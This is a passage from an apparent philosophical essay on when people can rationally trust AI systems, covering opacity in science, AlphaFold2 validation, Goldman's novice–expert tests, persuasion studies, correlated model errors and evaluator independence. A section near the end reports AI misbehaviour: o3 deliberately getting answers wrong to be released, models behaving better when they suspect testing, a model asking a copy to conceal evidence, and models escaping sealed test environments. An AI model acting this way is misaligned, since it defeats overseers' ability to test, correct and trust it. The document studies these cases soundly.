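Koskinen argues that no such person exists for many AI systems. Boge and Paul Grünke extend Humphreys's definitions by calling a process fundamentally opaque if no one can know all its relevant elements. Koskinen's argument depends on this stronger condition, since the biologist's ignorance would be harmless if the developers understood the system.

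Her example is an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colourful patch that people can print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then label the scene a toaster, whatever else is in it. The researchers had an idea why, but the reason is not entirely clear. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but might not notice a subtler mistake. Instruments can also contain the kind of value judgement that Wilholt described, such as how many false alarms to accept. If training settles such a question without anyone deciding it, there is nobody whose judgement other scientists can trust.

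Koskinen agrees with Duede that the opacity of AI is harmless when scientists use a network to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means.

### Quasi-agents and extended agents

One solution would be to accept AI systems as "quasi-agents" in research teams, which scientists would depend on as they depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Koskinen thinks this describes current practice fairly well but does not make that practice acceptable, because an AI system can't take responsibility for its part in the research.

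Another way out is to treat the scientist and the AI system as one extended agent, with the scientist answering for the whole. This resembles the hybrid agent that Ferrario and colleagues proposed as the real expert. Koskinen considers three philosophical accounts of people and their tools:

- Ronald Giere held that the Hubble telescope, its computers and its astronomers produce knowledge together, but that only the people are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. His account assumes that someone is responsible for knowing whether each piece of equipment works properly.
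- Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow an instrument to become part of an agent, provided that the person would notice and respond if something went wrong. A scientist with an opaque classifier would notice only the obvious mistakes.
- Andy Clark rejects the monitoring requirement. People don't monitor how their own memory works, he argues, so they need not monitor a tool that has become part of their mind.

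Only Clark's account seems to leave room for opaque AI, but Koskinen gives several reasons why it does not help. Clark still expects people to be careful while they are learning to use a new tool. A scientist who has stopped thinking about a familiar microscope can step back and explain how it works, or ask its makers. Neither is possible with an opaque network. Clark and David Chalmers also say that a tool is part of someone's mind only if the person accepts what it provides more or less automatically. This seems to me to rule out using Clark's account here, because a responsible scientist would check an AI system's outputs rather than accept them automatically.

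Koskinen also rejects the argument that human minds are just as opaque as neural networks. Scientists accept a claim because of the evidence for it, whatever mental process produced it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but has to support it with evidence that others can examine. When a claim comes from an opaque network, the network's output may be the only evidence for it.

### What responsibility requires

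Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen asks too much. He points out that much of the AI used in science, such as decision trees and linear regression, is transparent, and that simple models often match complex ones on well-structured data. This fairly limits her conclusion, though it applies less to images, text or protein structures.

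Peters's main reply concerns what it means to take responsibility for a system. He reads Koskinen as requiring a person to know everything relevant about how the system works internally. He proposes that the person need only be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can meet this weaker condition even if the system is opaque.

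Peters supports the weaker condition with two examples. Parents are commonly liable for damage caused by a three-year-old, although they often don't know why the child did it and nobody fully understands the child's brain. Researchers also don't fully understand their own minds. If taking responsibility required complete understanding, they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions, which Peters considers absurd.

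The example of the child shows that people can answer for damage without understanding its cause, but vouching for a claim is different. Parents pay for a neighbour's window that their child breaks, but their liability gives the neighbour no reason to believe the child's claim that there is a fox in the garden. A company can likewise compensate patients harmed by its software without being able to assure a doctor that a particular output is true, and scientists who build on an output need that kind of assurance.

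The example of the researchers is harder to answer. Koskinen's paper already contains a partial reply, which is that scientists have to justify their claims publicly, however they reached them. Peters responds that the reasons scientists give are often rationalisations after the fact, and that software can produce similar explanations for the outputs of opaque models. But an explanation of an output isn't necessarily evidence that the output is true. The chemist's argument may be good even if it didn't lead the chemist to the idea, because others can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An accurate explanation of the solubility prediction might show only that the network relied on the molecule's size, which is a poor reason to believe that the compound dissolves. If an explanation supplies independent evidence, scientists can rely on that evidence instead of the network.

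Like Ryan, Peters worries about letting developers avoid responsibility for their products. He wants developers to explain their design decisions and what they did to avoid errors, and independent bodies to audit the results. Koskinen could welcome these measures and still say that they give scientists somebody to trust about how the system was built and tested, but not about a particular output.

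### How AlphaFold2 was tested

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's view. Nobody understands everything the network learned in training, yet biologists have good reason to rely on it. Ortmann argues that an opaque system needs reliability, not trust. Empirical tests must have established that it is reliable in the context where scientists use it, and trustworthy researchers must have carried out those tests properly.

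DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a biennial contest in predicting protein structures. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out by experiment, or soon will, but have not made public. They send the amino acid sequences to the contestants, who predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. AlphaFold2's median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

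AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score between 0 and 100, which estimates how well that part of the predicted structure would match an experimental one. DeepMind treats scores above 90 as very high confidence and advises against interpreting regions that score below 50, many of which may have no fixed shape. A separate score estimates how accurately the model places parts of the protein relative to each other.

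These scores are part of the output, like a chatbot's "I am certain", and need testing. Researchers can compare them with structures that laboratories determine later, and high scores do generally go with accurate predictions. But when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data in 2023, they found that even some with very high confidence were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. Even so, tested scores give scientists some of what Duede said they lacked, a way of telling where a model is likely to fail.

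Ortmann's conclusion is closer to Koskinen's view than it may seem, because it still depends on trust in people. Biologists who rely on CASP trust its organisers to keep the answers secret and its assessors to score fairly, and a breach of that trust would be a betrayal. But Koskinen thinks some of the trusted people must know how the system works, while Ortmann thinks it is enough for them to know how well it works and in what range of cases.

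Duede's history of instruments supports Ortmann on this point. If scientists could use an instrument only when somebody understood it, Galileo should not have relied on his telescope. Koskinen could reply that science now has higher standards, or that a telescope contains no hidden value judgements. The second reply is somewhat persuasive for medical classifiers, but less so for a system that predicts the positions of atoms.

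### From proteins to open questions

The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of experimentally determined protein structures, held about 170,000 in 2020. By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that most scientists take these predictions at face value. Drug researchers use them to design molecules, which they later test in a laboratory, but they generally do not test the predicted protein structures.

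Zakharova argues that standard methods of validation cannot establish AlphaFold's reliability for structures that nobody knows. This goes too far, because CASP tests systems on structures that the contestants do not know. A more modest worry is that some proteins are much harder to study than others, so a blind test on the proteins that experimenters chose and managed to analyse is weaker evidence about the rest.

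She also doubts that a prediction about a particular case can be scientific knowledge unless it follows from a known principle. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they can derive it from a theory of how comets move, but nobody knows a general principle of protein folding. Zakharova nevertheless holds that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and concludes that such knowledge can rest on principles that are opaque to every human being. That is a lot to accept in order to call the predictions knowledge. AlphaFold's success does not prove that it has found a general principle, and a biologist can use a well-tested prediction with a confidence score whether or not it counts as knowledge.

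Ortmann's approach suits protein structure unusually well because there are a great many questions of the same kind, laboratories keep finding answers independently, and the tested cases resemble many of the untested ones. Few open questions have these features. If someone asks an AI system why a civilisation collapsed, or which theory of consciousness is correct, there may never be an agreed answer to compare with its output.

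The problem is worse when few questions have been settled. If a system correctly answers 100 out of 100 blind questions, randomly sampled from the relevant kind, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%. If only five such questions have been settled and it answers all five correctly, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 45%. Testers could add older questions with well-known answers, but those answers may have been in the system's training data. Solved questions are also probably easier on average than open ones, so a good score on them may exaggerate how well the system will do on open ones.

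A further limit, according to *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), is that the methods that make generative AI reliable in science depend on established knowledge of the subject, which scientists use to filter the outputs. Without such knowledge, it may be impossible to build a reliable procedure around the AI system. AlphaFold2's designers could draw on geometry, evolutionary biology and decades of laboratory measurements. Scientists working on a poorly understood subject have much less to draw on, though that may be where they most want help.

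An open question is less of a problem if the answer is easier to check than to find. A chemist can make a molecule that an AI system suggests and see whether it dissolves, and then the system's record no longer matters. A historian who gets a new explanation for the collapse of a civilisation can check the cited evidence, but no contest like CASP measures how often such explanations are right.

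## Judging an AI by its arguments and by agreement among AIs

When nobody has tested an AI system on questions like the user's, the user has to look for other signs that it is right. Laypeople face the same difficulty when human experts disagree. Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in a wall. One engineer says the ground under the house is sinking, and another says the plaster has only shrunk. Hardwig thought that a layperson in this position had no rational way to choose. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks the layperson often has some evidence for choosing. He asks how someone without expertise can tell which supposed expert to believe, which is the novice–expert problem.

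Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. Scientists who judge each other are better off, because they can start from their own views. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. He lists five kinds of evidence that might do a similar job for experts:

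- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using any of these tests well takes expertise, but the tests remain the usual starting point.

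Nothing on the list requires the source to be a person. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial stock of true beliefs about a field, more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it. For anyone willing to count stored information as belief, this definition is easier to apply to an AI system than Hardwig's, which required a sustained inquiry. A homeowner who sends photographs of the crack to two chatbots and gets two different answers therefore has much the same problem as one who has called out two engineers. Arguments and agreement are the natural tests to try, since the homeowner can get both from the chatbots.

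### Following an argument and judging the arguer

An expert's argument can help a novice in two ways. The first is what Goldman calls direct justification, in which the novice sees that the premises are true and support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion for those reasons. Suppose an engineer says that the crack is wider at the top than at the bottom, and that this pattern means one end of the house is sinking. The homeowner can measure the crack but can't tell whether the pattern means that the house is sinking, and the other engineer may deny that it does. Goldman calls a claim exoteric if a novice can check it and esoteric if only specialists can. Experts' arguments contain so many esoteric claims that direct justification is hard to get.

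In indirect justification, the novice judges the arguer. If one engineer answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, the homeowner may infer that the first engineer knows more, since that would explain the performance, and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman thinks Hardwig gave this possibility too little attention. The homeowner lacks the engineer's reasons for thinking the house is sinking, but can have other reasons for thinking this engineer has the better case.

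Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning, from his writing on expert witnesses, that a person's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

Quick answers to objections are evidence of expertise only because they are hard to produce without it. An engineer who can answer every objection has usually spent years working on cracked walls. A chatbot can write a plausible objection to almost any claim within seconds, whichever side it is on. A homeowner with a cracked wall can test this by asking a chatbot to argue that the house is sinking and then, in a new conversation, that the plaster has shrunk. If the chatbot defends both views equally easily, the ease of its defence isn't evidence of what caused the crack.

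### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people at persuading others. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

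| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional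 canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

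Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This weakens the case for judging an AI by how well it argues. A useful sign of expertise has to be more common among sources that know the answer than among those that don't, and these participants responded to the number of claims whether or not the claims were true. But the experiments don't show that chatbots generally mislead people. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The participants also didn't have to choose between experts on a factual question.

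Most of the effect also wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But the effect fades too late to help a homeowner who has to decide this week whether to pay for new foundations.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. These steps can make the answers more accurate. They also seem to show how the model got from the photograph to the verdict, but Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users often see only a label such as "analysing" or a summary, which a smaller model may have written.

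Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so about 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

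If a homeowner can check every step of the reasoning, it makes no difference whether that reasoning produced the answer. But a homeowner who can't follow the steps, and is only impressed by how careful they look, is treating them as a sign that careful work produced the answer. That inference fails if the answer came from something else. An engineer who presents pages of calculations but took the verdict from a neighbour misleads a client in the same way.

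Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning also makes it easier for people to defer. When a model writes that it is "reconsidering the evidence", it appears to think, and so looks like something that could be trusted with a judgement. To defer, users must also believe that the system knows more than they do, since people don't defer to everyone who can think.

Their argument is mainly conceptual, with some evidence from other researchers. They cite work suggesting that a supposed explanation can increase trust in an AI system even when the explanation's content is random. They also report that fewer than 1% of people who get one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it. That figure is weak evidence of deference, because many of those people may not care much whether the summary is right.

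Lack and colleagues go too far when they conclude that training in the use of AI should warn people against asking models for their reasons. A homeowner who is told only that the house is sinking has nothing to check, but if the reason given includes the width of the crack, they can measure it. Reasons that only a specialist could assess are much less useful. The dissertation *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* describes a doctor explaining how she decided on the drug doses and timings in a cancer treatment plan. The more fully she sets out her reasoning, the less likely a patient is to be able to tell whether it supports the plan.

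### When agreement adds evidence

A homeowner who can't settle the matter by the arguments can ask more sources. Goldman shows that it can be a mistake to side with the majority, even when ten engineers say that the house is sinking and only two say that it isn't. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, even though each of them is just as reliable as the guru.

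Goldman supports this with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the claim that the house is sinking, and let X and Y be two sources. How strongly X's word supports H depends on the ratio

P(X says H, if H is true) / P(X says H, if H is false).

If Y then says the same, one multiplies this by a second ratio, which takes X's answer as given:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

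If Y follows X regardless of the truth, Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false. The second ratio is then 1, and Y adds no evidence. The same holds for an imperfect follower who agrees with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false.

Now suppose two chatbots each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, whichever answer is correct. Over 1,000 questions, what their agreement is worth depends on how far their errors coincide:

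| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| Second errs in half the cases where the first does | 850 | 50 | 100 | 94.4% |
| All shared | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 9 to 1 that the first chatbot's answer is right. Agreement from an independent chatbot multiplies those odds by 9, giving 81 to 1. Agreement from a chatbot that shares half of the first one's errors multiplies them by only about 1.9, giving 17 to 1.

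Disagreement between chatbots is also useful because it can expose errors. If a second chatbot shares 50 of the first one's 100 errors, it will contradict the first on the other 50. The homeowner won't know which chatbot is wrong, but will know that those questions need more work.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. One objection to the principle is that followers may have chosen their guru with care. If many sensible people separately chose the same guru, that is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if none of them checks what the guru says. This evidence helps only a novice who doesn't already know how reliable the guru is. The objection is also hard to apply to a language model that its developers trained on another model's answers, because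 the trained model did not choose which model to learn from.

According to Goldman, a second source can be partly independent of the first either by reaching its answer separately, as a second eyewitness does, or by critically examining the first source's reasons before agreeing. He thinks a novice may often presume some independence among scientists, who tend to criticise each other's views. Whether a similar presumption is reasonable for language models is an empirical question.

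### How far the errors of language models coincide

AI companies train their models separately, but on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models are likely to share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. The errors of more accurate models tended to coincide more, even when the models came from different companies. These figures measure something different from those in the table, because two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer.

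Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a case closer to the example of the two chatbots. They asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 1 would mean that they shared every error. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. If two chatbots that are each right 90% of the time had this correlation, the second would err in about 60% of the cases where the first did. When the two agreed, they would be right about 93.4% of the time.

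Statisticians convert such results into an equivalent number of independent judges by dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The three models count as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, but voting also gained little here. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average model. On a second dataset, the majority was right only 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average model.

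Consulting models from different companies did not make the errors more independent. Across six leading models, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's models. Smaller models that anyone can download made errors that were barely correlated with those of the leading ones (0.07), but they were right only about 66% of the time. A majority vote of five such models and the six leading ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. For a homeowner who looks for independent sources, the lower accuracy of those sources can therefore cancel the benefit of their independence.

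In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Because the models shared errors, the nine counted as only about 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right about 90.9% of those, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still good evidence, since a typical model was right only about 68% of the time. Human annotators were more independent, counting as 5.8 judges. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

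Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker test, because its answers share whatever fault the model has. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which versions of GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. On most graduate-level science questions, the full model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48% of these questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so this rate may not hold for current ones. More consistent answers were somewhat more likely to be correct, but this relationship was weakest in the most consistent model.

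Some reported correlations are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the probability a model gave minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On this measure, two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false beliefs. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

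Models may also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, the remaining overlap was modest, about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often one expects independent models to agree.

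The correction matters for explaining why models make the same mistakes, but a homeowner can mostly ignore it. Suppose both chatbots say the house is sinking because they mistake shrinkage cracks for subsidence, which looks similar in photographs. Even though neither copied the other, the second would probably have agreed whether or not the house was sinking, so its agreement adds little. None of these researchers asked about cracked walls, so the homeowner also has to guess how well their figures apply.

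Having one model check another may not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This only partly tests critical review, since the marking model compared answers without examining the reasons for them. For the homeowner, a measurement would be a better check than another chatbot. An engineer can fix a gauge across the crack and read it over several months, which provides evidence that none of the chatbots had.

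## Judging an AI by its evaluators, its interests and its record

The homeowner with the cracked wall can still try Goldman's other three tests, which apply to the source rather than its answer. The homeowner can check what qualified people think of the source, whether anything biases it and how often it has been right.

### Who examines AI systems

A structural engineer usually has a degree and often a licence. Goldman regards these as a kind of agreement among experts, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider the field's basic methods and facts. A homeowner can rely on the examiners without knowing any engineering.

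Nobody licenses chatbots to diagnose cracks, and the nearest thing to examiners is a handful of organisations that test the most capable AI systems. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models for dangers before their release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which describes its rules in *ARC Prize Verified*, uses puzzles and games to compare AI systems with people. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Developers also test their own models and publish the results. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI judges its new models by its own safety framework.

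| Evaluator | Main source of money | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, none from AI companies | Needs access to unreleased models; gets free use of others |
| UK AISI | British government, £66 million a year | Needs access to unreleased models |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Donations, some from AI companies | Tests the models of its sponsors |
| Epoch AI | Grants and donations | Has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic; owns some AI stocks |
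| Developers | Their own business | Test their own products |

Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, told The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs that gives this worry some support. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid for trials of the more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but a reader who knows nothing else about two studies has a reason to prefer the independent one.

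Some evaluators take precautions against influence from their sponsors. Five AI companies sponsored ARC Prize's third set of tests, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*. The foundation excludes staff and board members with an interest in a company from decisions about that company's results, and it does not let sponsors delay publication. A panel of academics reviews the methods, though not each result.

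Evaluators can avoid depending on AI companies for money more easily than for access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

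METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with four companies. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It deserves credit for saying so, since outsiders could hardly have found out otherwise.

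In October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk staff, including company computers and internal tools. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance but can't block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, though its own arrangement is voluntary and banks can't refuse their examiners.

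Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even if these organisations were perfectly independent, their evaluations would not help the homeowner much. An engineering licence covers buildings, but these organisations mostly examine other things, such as whether a model is good at mathematics or likely to escape its developer's control. Those results provide very little evidence of whether it can diagnose a crack from a photograph.

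### Errors aimed at the reader

Hardwig thought that a layperson depends on an expert's character as well as competence. Goldman likewise points out that experts' interests can lead them to lie, or can distort their opinions even when they are sincere. For example, an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a financial reason to give strong testimony, because future work depends on it.

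A thermometer that reads two degrees low does so whether or not the nurse hopes for a fever. But an engineer who also sells foundations may make errors that favor a sale at the client's expense. Some errors of AI systems seem to be biased in a similar way, even if nobody intended it.

The best-known case is flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that several chatbots gave up correct answers when users questioned them, and tended to agree with opinions users expressed. Training on people's ratings seems to be part of the cause, since people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

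Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of cracks when the user asks neutrally, and the house is as likely to be sinking as not. Its verdict that the plaster has only shrunk is then 90% likely to be true. Now suppose the homeowner mentions that new foundations would be ruinous. The chatbot says "shrinkage" in 98% of the cases where that is the cause, but also in 40% of the cases where the house is sinking. The reassuring verdict is now only about 71% likely to be true, since

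98 / (98 + 40) = 0.71.

If the chatbot instead says the house is sinking, it is about 97% likely to be right (60 out of 62). Bad news from a chatbot that flatters is good evidence, as it is from a person who flatters. A tester who asked only neutral questions would report 90% accuracy and miss the effect of the flattery.

An answer is accurate if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. It isn't obvious that an AI system believes anything, but testers can measure something similar. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published a test called MASK, in which a model answers a neutrally worded question and then answers it again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. A second answer that contradicts the first counts as a lie. Larger models answered the neutral questions more accurately but were not more honest, so a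 good accuracy score can't replace a test of honesty.

In September 2025, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model found a document saying that a model that did too well on a chemistry test would not be released, and it deliberately got some answers wrong. Training against such behaviour cut o3's covert actions from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that they misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

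The models and scenarios were old by 2026, and the scenarios were artificial, but later evidence suggests the same thing. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments that were supposed to be sealed off and into the real systems of outside organisations. Overstepping a limit isn't lying, but a user who can't see what a system did has to rely on the system's account of it.

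METR found the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it was so overt. METR reasoned that if OpenAI noticed this, the company would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. Fewer observed errors are therefore weaker evidence of reliability in an AI than in a thermometer, which can't learn to hide its errors.

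### What this does to the instrument view

The instrument view seems harder to defend if a system's reliability depends on what the user hopes to hear or on whether anyone is checking. Defenders can reply that flattery and concealment are failures like any others and that testing can measure them. To measure flattery, a tester can ask each question three times, once neutrally and once with a hint in each direction, and count how often the answer changes.

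Ordinary machines can also behave differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the fumes on the road. People blamed Volkswagen for the deception and did not conclude that the cars were dishonest.

This reply is good but incomplete. A user can allow for an AI system's misleading behaviour without regarding the system as an agent capable of betrayal. The Volkswagen case differs, though, because somebody at the company decided how the software would recognise a test, and investigators could read the program. Developers may never have intended a language model to react to tests, and they can't look up what it reacts to. Testing is also much better at ruling out flattery than test awareness, because the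 test itself triggers the behaviour the tester wants to rule out. The closest equivalent to measuring emissions on the road is monitoring the system in real use, which METR credits OpenAI with doing inside the company.

So even on the instrument view, the homeowner needs evidence about something like honesty. The evidence has to show that the chatbot's errors don't depend on who is asking or watching.

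### When a prediction comes due

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. But a novice who can't tell whether today's answer is right presumably couldn't tell whether past answers were right either.

He answers that a claim may need an expert to assess it at one time but not at another. In 2001, only someone with astronomical training could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to see for themselves. If the same person's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still see that it runs again after the mechanic has left.

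Luck is a poor explanation for a correct answer when there are many possible answers. A person who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right about once in 1,000 attempts, but a doctor who picks at random from 10,000 medicines, only one of which works, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

A chatbot could build up a record by making predictions that people can check. If it says that the house is sinking and that the crack will be two millimetres wider by spring, the homeowner can check the prediction then with a ruler. Predictions are also useful for testing AI because the answer can't have been in the training data if it didn't yet exist. But one wall gives only one result, and the developer may have replaced the model by spring.

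Goldman also allows us to treat people trained by a proven expert as experts, since they probably learned the same facts and methods. A model's good record is a weaker reason to trust its next version, because retraining that improves a model in one respect can make it worse in another, as the GPT-4o update shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a firm of surveyors has used a chatbot on 300 walls, later learned the true cause each time, and found no mistakes. How often might the chatbot still be wrong? If it fails at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is

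(1 − *p*)^*n*,

which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 30 it could say only that the rate was below about 10%, and to get down to one failure in 10,000 it would need 30,000 clean cases. A single mistake in the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

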